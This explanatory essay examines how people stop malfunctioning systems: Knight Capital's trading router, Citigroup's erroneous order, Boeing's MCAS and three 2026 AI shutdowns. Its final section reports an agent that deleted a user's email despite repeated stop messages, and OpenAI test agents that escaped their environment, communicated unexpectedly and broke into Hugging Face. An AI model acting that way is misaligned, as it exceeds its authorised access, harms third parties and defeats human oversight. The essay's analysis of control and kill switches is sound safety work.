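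The command to Galaxy 15 never got through, whereas Starship's destruct command set off every charge. But the charges were too weak to destroy the rocket quickly. Foust reports in *Starship after the dust settles* that Musk said the rocket needed more detonation cord, a rope-like explosive, particularly for high altitudes. Testing the detonators alone could not have revealed this weakness, because they worked.

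The final report on the accident listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. SpaceX said in September 2023 that it had improved and requalified the system. To get permission for another launch, the company had to show the FAA that it had carried out the corrective actions.

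## Knight Capital, 2012: 45 minutes to stop a trading program

On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The program ran on Knight's own servers and the firm's staff could change it at any time, whereas Intelsat could not get a command through to its satellite.

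The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, described the accident in a 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings. At the time, the firm's trading for itself and its customers made up about 10% of all trading in listed US shares.

### One server in eight

The program was an order router called SMARS. It split a customer's order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. To fill an order for 1,000 shares, for example, it might send ten orders for 100. A program like this has to count the shares it has already traded, or it will keep sending orders after the customer's order is complete.

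SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved Power Peg's counter to an earlier point in the router's code. Knight didn't test Power Peg again after the move, so nobody noticed that it would no longer stop.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange trading program for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote code to handle the program's orders, intending it to replace the old Power Peg function. They also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. An order marked "yes" would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

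From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one of them. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work, and nobody did. Installing software in stages usually helps engineers catch problems early, but it probably could not here, because the orders that would trigger the fault would not arrive until the exchange's program started.

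### The morning of 1 August

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. SMARS was processing some early orders, and another Knight system began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before 9:30, all referring to the code that was about to cause the damage. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault. Early alerts at an AI company in 2026 also failed to lead to a stop.

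When the market opened at 9:30, seven of the servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and rapidly sent out child orders, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete but could not pass this on to SMARS.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The tool staff used to watch the firm's positions did not display the limits or raise an alarm. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so some of its figures that morning were wrong. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

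The technology team looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. The SEC gave no times for the steps the team took, one of which was to remove the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers started Power Peg too.

By the time the orders stopped, at about 10:15, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. The SEC did not explain how Knight stopped the orders.

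Growing at its average rate, the unwanted position would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about one second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce the limit.

### Repairing a system while it runs

Removing the new code was a reasonable guess, since engineers often go back to the previous version when trouble starts on the first day of new software. But this works only if the previous version can correctly handle what the rest of the system is now sending it. Knight had changed both the code and the meaning of the flag, and its staff undid only the change to the code.

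People try to repair a system while it runs because this keeps the service going for customers. But the harm also continues while they look for the cause, and every attempted repair is an untested change to a machine that is already misbehaving. Intelsat had time for weeks of attempts because Galaxy 15 was drifting slowly. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

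Disconnecting a machine is safer than changing its software. A router with no connection to the market cannot send any more orders, whatever is wrong with it, but a software change might make it send more, as happened at Knight.

Knight might not have needed to disconnect all of SMARS. Engineers could have found the one bad server among eight in three trials by disconnecting four, checking whether the unwanted orders stopped, and then halving the remaining candidates twice more. But staff would have had to suspect a single server and have quick, accurate readings, which their monitoring tool was not providing.

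### The decision nobody had made in advance

The staff could stop SMARS without understanding the fault, as long as they knew it was making trades nobody wanted and were willing to disconnect it. The SEC criticized Knight for having no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, but did not suggest that the firm lacked the means to do so.

Disconnecting SMARS would have left some customers' orders unfilled, because it normally handled at least 1% of trading in listed US shares. Knight would also still have held everything it had bought so far and could have lost more as prices moved. If the strange position had turned out to be a bookkeeping error, someone would have had to explain why the firm had stopped serving its customers.

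Suppose disconnecting costs D, the fault loses L per minute, and finding it will take t minutes. If q is the probability that the fault is real, it pays to disconnect first whenever

D < q × L × t

If a real fault would lose $10 million a minute, a 10% chance of one and an expected search of five minutes would justify a disconnection costing up to $5 million. Knight's staff did not know what disconnecting would cost, and they could only guess how long the search would take. Engineers who think they are about to find a fault will always expect to need only a few more minutes, so they can keep deciding to wait until 45 minutes have passed. A rule made beforehand, such as disconnecting at a certain loss or after a certain time, takes that judgment away from them.

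One of Knight's trading groups already had such rules, which automatically shut down certain strategies if they passed set limits on profit and loss. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to trade on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that desk's system so that it would stop quoting prices after a single trade, but did not consider broadly whether its other systems had adequate controls.

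John Allspaw, an engineer who writes about how people deal with software failures, objects to this kind of criticism. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), on the blog Kitchen Soap, he argued that the SEC's order cannot serve as a post-mortem, which should explain how an event happened. Allspaw (2019) complained that hindsight bias ran through the public commentary on Knight. He contrasted Knight with the New York Stock Exchange's 2015 trading halt in a discussion of "sacrifice decisions", in which people give up one goal, such as staying open, to protect a more important one.

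He has a point. The SEC was investigating whether Knight had broken a rule, and we learn little from its list of missing procedures about what the staff could see or why removing the new code made sense to them. But this is a better argument against blaming the staff than against the SEC's remedy. If we cannot expect people under pressure to find the cause in time, they need permission to stop the machine without finding it.

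### Limits and kill functions

Knight broke the SEC's market access rule. The SEC had adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the department had mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

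Knight paid a penalty of $12 million, less than 3% of what it lost in the accident, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the rule.

European law also requires a kill switch. Under Article 12 of a 2017 regulation, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to. It must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. That information might have shortened the search at Knight. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that firms can combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button, as long as a single decision can withdraw all their orders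 at once.

This kill function would not have saved Knight by itself. It cancels orders that are still waiting at an exchange, but Knight lost its money on orders that had already been filled. SMARS could also have quickly sent new orders to replace any that staff canceled, so they would have had to block new orders too.

Another 2017 regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reproduces in its handbook, requires a second switch outside the firm. A trading venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, including when the member asks it to because a technical problem prevents the member from deleting them. This gives some protection against a common-cause failure, since a fault in the firm's computers need not affect the exchange's. The venue can also cancel orders when it finds erroneous duplicates, so it does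 not always have to wait for the firm to notice.

In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, so that an algorithm cannot get stuck in a loop. This check targets the fault that ruined Knight. ESMA also says that a firm using another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent, and recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changing the logic of its kill switch.

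### How well the controls work

Regulators have published more about whether firms have such controls than about how well the controls stop a malfunctioning program. ESMA found that most firms had built in checks on outgoing orders, but that their practices were "not always robust". The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms and found adequate checks on outgoing orders at all of them. Some still lacked formal written procedures for installing new algorithms, the kind of task in which Knight's technician missed a server in 2012. The FCA reported no results for the firms' kill switches.

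A mistake at Citigroup in London gives a better idea of what happens in practice. On 2 May 2022 a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). A pop-up window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden.

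Before anyone noticed the mistake, automatic limits then blocked or suspended orders worth about $418 billion, or 94% of the total, but left nearly $25 billion free to trade. Citigroup's New York desk had a limit on the total value of such a basket of shares that would have canceled the whole order, but the London desk did not. Another control suspended trading in any stock whose price had moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

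The staff monitoring trades did worse than the automatic limits. One desk was covering for colleagues on leave and did not pass on 284 alerts about very large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. That team raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the order. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its trading systems one at a time, but not how an order would pass through several of them.

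The trader noticed the problem about ten minutes after the selling began and took another three and a half minutes to stop it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The trader knew exactly what was wrong and had a cancel command, but the command worked only "after several attempts". The FCA did not explain why the earlier attempts failed.

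## Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019: switching off a system the pilots had not been told about

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flying a Boeing 737 MAX from Bali to Jakarta used cockpit switches to turn off a malfunctioning automatic system they had never heard of, and landed safely. The next morning another crew took off in the same plane, which still had the fault. They did not use the switches, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX used the switches but still crashed about six minutes after starting their takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

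### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down when the angle passed a threshold.

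The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight, so one faulty sensor was enough to activate it. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, explained in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that two computers took turns running MCAS from flight to flight, and that each read only the sensor on its own side.

MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It moved the stabilizer by about 0.27 degrees per second for up to ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with thumb switches on the control wheel, which drove the same electric motor. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again. The motor ran more slowly for pilots, at about 0.2 degrees per second judging by Lion Air's flight data, so they needed 13 or 14 seconds to undo ten seconds of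 MCAS.

In earlier 737s, a pilot could block any command to tilt the stabilizer nose-down simply by pulling back on the control column. On the MAX, Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back. An international review of the aircraft's certification, quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), noted that on every earlier Boeing, moving the column was enough to stop a runaway stabilizer.

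Before the first crash, neither the pilots' manuals nor their training gave any guidance on MCAS. KNKT listed this as a contributing factor in the accident.

The manuals did have a checklist for a runaway stabilizer, in which pilots used two cutout switches behind the thrust levers. Moving either switch to "cutout" cut power to the stabilizer motor. This stopped MCAS and any other source of wrong commands from driving the motor, but it also disabled the pilots' thumb switches. The pilots then had to move the stabilizer by hand, turning a wheel beside their seats.

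### Lion Air 043: a stop that lasted one flight

The Lion Air aircraft had been showing speed and altitude faults for several days. In Bali an engineer replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a used one, which then read about 21 degrees higher than the sensor on the right side. He did not have the recommended test equipment, so he used an alternative test, and he did not record the readings.

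On flight 043 that evening, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started during takeoff and continued throughout the flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and they trimmed it back up. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the crew then noticed that the stabilizer was moving by itself, and the captain moved the switches to cutout. When he moved them back to normal, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

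The experiment showed the captain that the switches stopped the problem, even though he did not know the cause. But the crew logged only disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light. Engineers in Jakarta flushed air-pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. The crew had stopped MCAS for one flight, but nobody had found the bad sensor or warned the next crew about the stabilizer.

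### Lion Air 610: ten minutes without the switches

Flight 610 left Jakarta at about 6:20 a.m. on 29 October. Two minutes later the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain then had the flaps extended again, which accidentally disabled MCAS for about two and a half minutes. When the crew retracted the flaps, they turned MCAS back on without knowing it. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the retraction.

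Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept trimming the nose back up while the first officer spent more than a minute finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed. That checklist was a reasonable choice, since the two airspeed displays disagreed, but the instruction to use the cutout switches was in the checklist for a runaway stabilizer.

At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, but KNKT's timeline does not record him explaining the trimming that had kept the aircraft in the air. In the last 54 seconds of the recording, which ended at 6:31:54, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about ten. The stabilizer was almost at its nose-down limit, and the first officer was pulling on the column with a force of 93 pounds.

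### Ethiopian 302: the switches worked

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to follow the runaway stabilizer checklist and leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, Ethiopian investigators concluded that the pilots of Ethiopian 302 knew about the instructions Boeing issued after the first crash.

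Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) reconstructed the flight from Addis Ababa in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Just after takeoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS first activated at 05:40:00 universal time and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds. Each unit is one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down. The captain trimmed the nose up for only two seconds. MCAS activated again, and this time he trimmed for nine seconds, which brought the stabilizer back to 2.3.

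The first officer, who had flown only 361 hours, then suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. They cut the power at about 05:40:38. Five seconds later MCAS sent another nose-down command, but the stabilizer did not move.

Cutting the power had stopped the system, but it left the stabilizer at 2.3 units, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. At 05:41:54 the first officer tried the hand wheel and said it was not working. According to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023), French investigators from the BEA, who had helped with the inquiry, said the forces on both the column and the wheel became unmanageable because of high speed and too little electric trim. The aircraft was flying at 332 knots when the crew cut the power and later reached 375. Because the force of the air grows roughly with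 the square of the speed, the increase would have raised that force by about 28%.

By 05:43:11 the crew had restored power to the electric trim, which they used for two short inputs. At 05:43:21 MCAS activated again. It moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The recorders stopped at about 05:43:44.

### The same switches, three results

The crew of flight 043 needed to see that the stabilizer was moving when it should not and to know which switches cut its power, but they did not need to know what MCAS was.

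But the switches could not help the crew of flight 610, who did not recognise the problem as a runaway stabilizer. They had more than nine minutes after the first activation, so recognising the problem mattered more for them than acting quickly.

On Ethiopian 302 the crew recognised the problem and cut power to the electric trim within 40 seconds, but the stabilizer was still too far nose-down when they did. If the captain had held his thumb switch for about 12 more seconds before the cutout, the stabilizer would have returned to 4.6 units, its position before MCAS started, assuming it moved at the rate in the Lion Air data. MCAS could not have interfered, because the thumb switches overrode it while a pilot held them. The FAA's directive mentioned that pilots could relieve the forces with electric trim before cutting the power, but only as an option. The crew also had a good reason to cut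 the power quickly, because they had just watched MCAS push the nose down twice.

The captain of flight 043 had also turned the power back on, but he could treat this as a test and turn it off again when the problem returned. The Ethiopian crew were tired from pulling and had no other way to move the stabilizer. They broke the FAA's instruction by restoring power in an understandable attempt to get back a control they needed, but the same switches also brought back MCAS.

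A switch that disconnected only the automatic commands would have spared the pilots this choice, because the thumb switches would have kept working. It would be less useful if the fault were in the thumb switches or their wiring, so there is a case for having both this switch and the existing cutout. The cutout on the 737 MAX worked as its designers intended, whereas the shutdown button at Chernobyl may itself have set off the disaster. But the cutout also disabled the thumb switches, which were the pilots' best tool for correcting what the automatic commands had already done.

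### Three seconds

Boeing classified a mistaken MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, the second lowest of four levels, because it assumed that pilots would notice immediately and respond correctly. According to the NTSB, Boeing expected them to counter the movement with the control column, trim away the remaining force, and follow the runaway stabilizer checklist if the movement continued. According to the international review quoted by Satcom Guru, the time available for the first response was three seconds. MCAS moves the stabilizer by about 0.8 degrees in that time, compared with about 2.5 degrees during the first activation on Ethiopian 302.

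Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the bad sensor that would cause that movement. The pilots therefore had one problem to deal with and no misleading alarms.

On the real flights, the same sensor also set off the stick shaker and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings wrong. On Ethiopian 302, the stick shaker warned the captain of a stall, which usually means an aircraft is too slow, while another alarm correctly warned that it was too fast. As with Galaxy 15, the fault that caused the problem also made it harder to stop.

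In 2019 the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", as the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alarm that might accompany a fault before assuming that pilots will respond correctly.

Investigators later disagreed about the pilots' role in the Ethiopian crash. In December 2022 the EAIB blamed the crash on repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which the false sensor reading had triggered. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a central part but said the EAIB had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. In a further statement in 2023, it disputed several other findings. The BEA also considered the crew's performance "insufficiently addressed". It pointed to the captain's attempts to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was active and his failure to reduce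 thrust when the aircraft was going too fast.

John Lauber, a former NTSB member, said investigators should have explored more fully why the crew "failed to take meaningful action", according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. Javier de Luis, an MIT aerospace professor and the brother of one of the victims, was on the other side of the dispute.

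It is fair to criticize the pilots for leaving the thrust high. Slowing down would have made the trim wheel easier to turn, and they called out the speed several times without reducing it. But the bad sensor also contributed. The EAIB found that the disagreement between the two speed readings had stopped the flight computer from sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The crew received no explicit alert about this, and the engines stayed near takeoff thrust.

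The NTSB's work from 2019 is the best answer to those who stress the pilots' mistakes. If trained crews handled this fault correctly 99 times in 100, the chance that at least two crews out of three would fail would be only about three in 10,000. Three flights are a small sample, and other crews may have coped with the fault without anyone hearing of it, as nearly happened with flight 043. Still, the record fits badly with Boeing's assumption that pilots would reliably respond in time. Other crews could make the same mistakes, so investigators should study them and designers should not rely on pilots to avoid them.

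### The redesign

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These changes address three of the safety issues that the FAA (2022) listed in its review: MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabilizer.

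The limit on movement helps most with what went wrong on Ethiopian 302. A crew that cuts the power after one limited movement should still be able to hold the nose up, which gives them time to slow down and turn the trim wheel. Comparing the sensors makes it less likely that they will need the cutout, although a single cause could still make both sensors wrong in the same way.

Boeing also promised to update the manuals and pilot training, and to repair an alert that should have appeared when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing had discovered the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. Lion Air had not bought the display, so neither of its crews saw the alert.

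## Three AI shutdowns in 2026

The 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, but Boeing's engineers could have told them what it would do, because they had written its rules. Nobody can do that for a large AI model, not even the company that trained it. In 2026 people had to stop such models in three different situations. In February an AI researcher ran to her computer to stop an agent from deleting her email. In June the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers within hours of a government order. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, halted a test after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

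### Parameters and processors

A large AI model is a list of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the parameters in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result into a token, which is a word or part of a word. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation to produce the next one.

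Training sets a model's parameters by starting with random numbers and repeatedly adjusting them slightly in whatever direction improves the output. No programmer chooses them, and no line of code determines when the model deletes an email. Each behavior depends on a great many parameters, each of which also affects many other behaviors. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to particular ideas, but they are far from predicting everything it will do.

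Engineers can test the model on examples, but they cannot test every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts. An agent may read hundreds of thousands of tokens during a job, many of them from emails and web pages that its developers have never seen. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, acknowledged that it is hard to argue for a model's safety as rigorously as engineers do in aviation or nuclear power. It attributed this to "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

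People can cut off a model's computing power without understanding how the model works. The parameters are only a file, and processors must carry out roughly two operations per parameter in use to produce each token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token. If the processors stop, the model produces no more tokens. The people stopping it need to know which computers are running it and have control of them. They also need to act in time, because cutting the power does not undo anything the model has already done.

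### February: an agent that kept deleting

Summer Yue is Meta's director of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on its user's computer. Her copy ran on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and she sent it instructions from her phone through a messaging app.

Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. In posts that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she said this had been working well on a "toy inbox". Her real inbox was far bigger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history of a job gets too long, the agent program replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. In Yue's case, the shorter version left out her instruction to wait.

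The agent began deleting old mail. A screenshot in Willison's post shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of which included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," Yue wrote.

OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and confirms that Yue had to intervene physically. Her post does not describe what she did at the computer. The usual remedy is to end the program's processes, the running pieces of software that the operating system tracks. This stops an agent program just as it stops a frozen web browser.

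### Asking an agent and ending its program

An AI agent consists of a model that writes text and an ordinary program that acts on it. The program sends the model the history of the job and a list of available tools. The model sends back text, which may contain a command. The program carries out any command, adds the result to the history and sends everything to the model again. This loop normally ends when the model replies without a command.

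A "stop" message enters the loop as more text. For it to work, the program has to pass it to the model promptly, instead of holding it until the job is done, and the model has to respond by issuing no more commands. The screenshot does not show which step failed. Yue sent every stop message by the same route, as Intelsat did with its commands to Galaxy 15, so the last was probably not much more likely to work than the first.

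Ending the processes does not depend on the model's response. Once the operating system stops running the loop, nothing carries out the model's commands, including any already on their way. The model may go on serving other people from a distant data center, but it can no longer do anything to this user's mail.

Even after the user ends the processes, a mail service may complete a deletion it has already received, and some programs restart automatically. The user can guard against both a restart and a missed process by also revoking the agent's access to the mail account. That might be possible from a phone, although few people would think of it while their emails were being deleted.

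Developers can also build a stop command into the agent program, so that a word or button breaks the loop before the model sees any message. The command then works regardless of how the model would have replied. It still requires a working connection between the phone and the computer, and the program must check for the command often enough.

Nothing in Yue's account suggests that the agent was resisting shutdown, which researchers test for in laboratories. A lost instruction is enough to explain why it started deleting messages. Her small inbox could not have revealed the problem, because it never produced enough text to set off compaction. A mail account that let the agent read messages but not delete them would have been a better safeguard than an instruction, because the mail service enforces its permissions even if the model has lost the instruction.

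### June: two models withdrawn overnight

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Late that evening, the company disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Fable 5 was built on Mythos, with safeguards to keep users from reaching that model's powerful cybersecurity abilities. According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a way around those safeguards. The company replied that the method worked in only one instance and that other public models, including one of OpenAI's, could produce similar results.

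The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the order's most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. It applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and, as Kahn noted, Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

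That breadth explains why the shutdown went further than the order. A provider can usually estimate a customer's location, but not their nationality. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign nationals and the company could check everyone's nationality with 99.9% accuracy, it would still have left 100,000 foreign nationals with access, and the checks would have taken far longer than an evening. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company cut off all customers to ensure that it complied.

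Anthropic could, however, choose which models to disable. It left its less powerful ones running, including Claude Opus 4.8, so its customers still had models to use. It called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. A day after the order arrived, Bloomberg Law reported that both models were still unavailable.

### Stopping a model at its host

The provider of a hosted model can block one customer's account, refuse all requests for the model, end the processes that run it, or switch off the computers. A narrower stop does less damage to other customers, but the provider has to know more about where the problem is. Anthropic refused requests from everyone, which required no knowledge of who was misusing the models or whether anyone was.

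A model produces output only when a computer runs it on some input. If a provider refuses a customer's requests, an agent program on the customer's computer may keep running, but it gets no more replies from the model. In February Yue had to stop the program on her own computer, and in June Anthropic cut off the models that its customers' programs relied on. Either approach stops the exchange between program and model without needing the model's agreement, although a program that is still running may be able to switch to a different model.

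The models did not resist, but they had little opportunity to, so the shutdown is weak evidence of what a capable agent would do if it learned in the middle of a task that someone was about to stop it. It is better evidence of how Anthropic responds to a government order. Companies may be reluctant to switch off a source of revenue, but Anthropic shut down its best products within hours. It did so even though it disagreed with the order, had recently filed confidentially to sell its shares to the public, and had a valuation of $965 billion, according to Kahn.

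It might have acted more slowly on its own suspicions, without a legal order. Anthropic said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced after these events, addresses some of the same questions.

The order could work because these were hosted models. Anthropic could not have recalled copies of an open-weight model. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quoted, pointed out that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the 1990s controls on strong encryption, had generally failed.

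### July: the signs before the stop

In July 2026, research agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security weaknesses. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used only for internal research.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI controlled the computers, but its staff did not use that control for weeks. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had intended. The next clear warning came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

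Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal software service. The company took the service offline the next day, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders directing the response did not realise that the agents had been communicating on a large scale, or what that meant, although other employees had seen signs of it. The Lion Air engineers had made a similar mistake when they dealt only with the faults in the logbook.

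By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and they did the most damage to Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know for a week that its own agents were responsible.

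On 19 July, at 12:03 universal time, another security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Responders began stopping the active test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July the company found evidence linking the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, and it made this public the next day.

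OpenAI therefore had signs of trouble for nearly eight weeks before it halted the runs, which was 22 days after the on-call staff decided to let one continue. The staff had less information in June than investigators had in August, and strange behavior is to be expected in a test of hacking skills. But for that reason, such a test was also a poor setting for deciding case by case whether something looked strange enough to halt a run. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* described the company as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

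### Ten days to stop every copy

OpenAI took longer to find everything it had to stop than to stop the test itself. By 20 July it had blocked new runs of ExploitGym and cut off much of the research environment's network access. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the activity, and they had locked away the parameters. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

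That last checkpoint had kept running for six days after staff first reported that the model family was shut down. OpenAI does not suggest that it was doing any harm or had hidden itself. A large company may have many versions of a model running in different experiments, and staff cannot tell from a list alone whether one is missing. The model's parameters may have been impossible to interpret, but staff missed the checkpoint because they did not know which computers were running what.

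Stopping the whole test was also much more reliable than stopping agents one by one would have been. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, 700 of which took part in the attack, according to Forlini. If OpenAI had stopped those 700 one at a time, with the 99% success rate from the earlier example of 100 copies, it would have missed seven on average. Blocking the test avoided most of that problem because the agents all depended on the same system to run.

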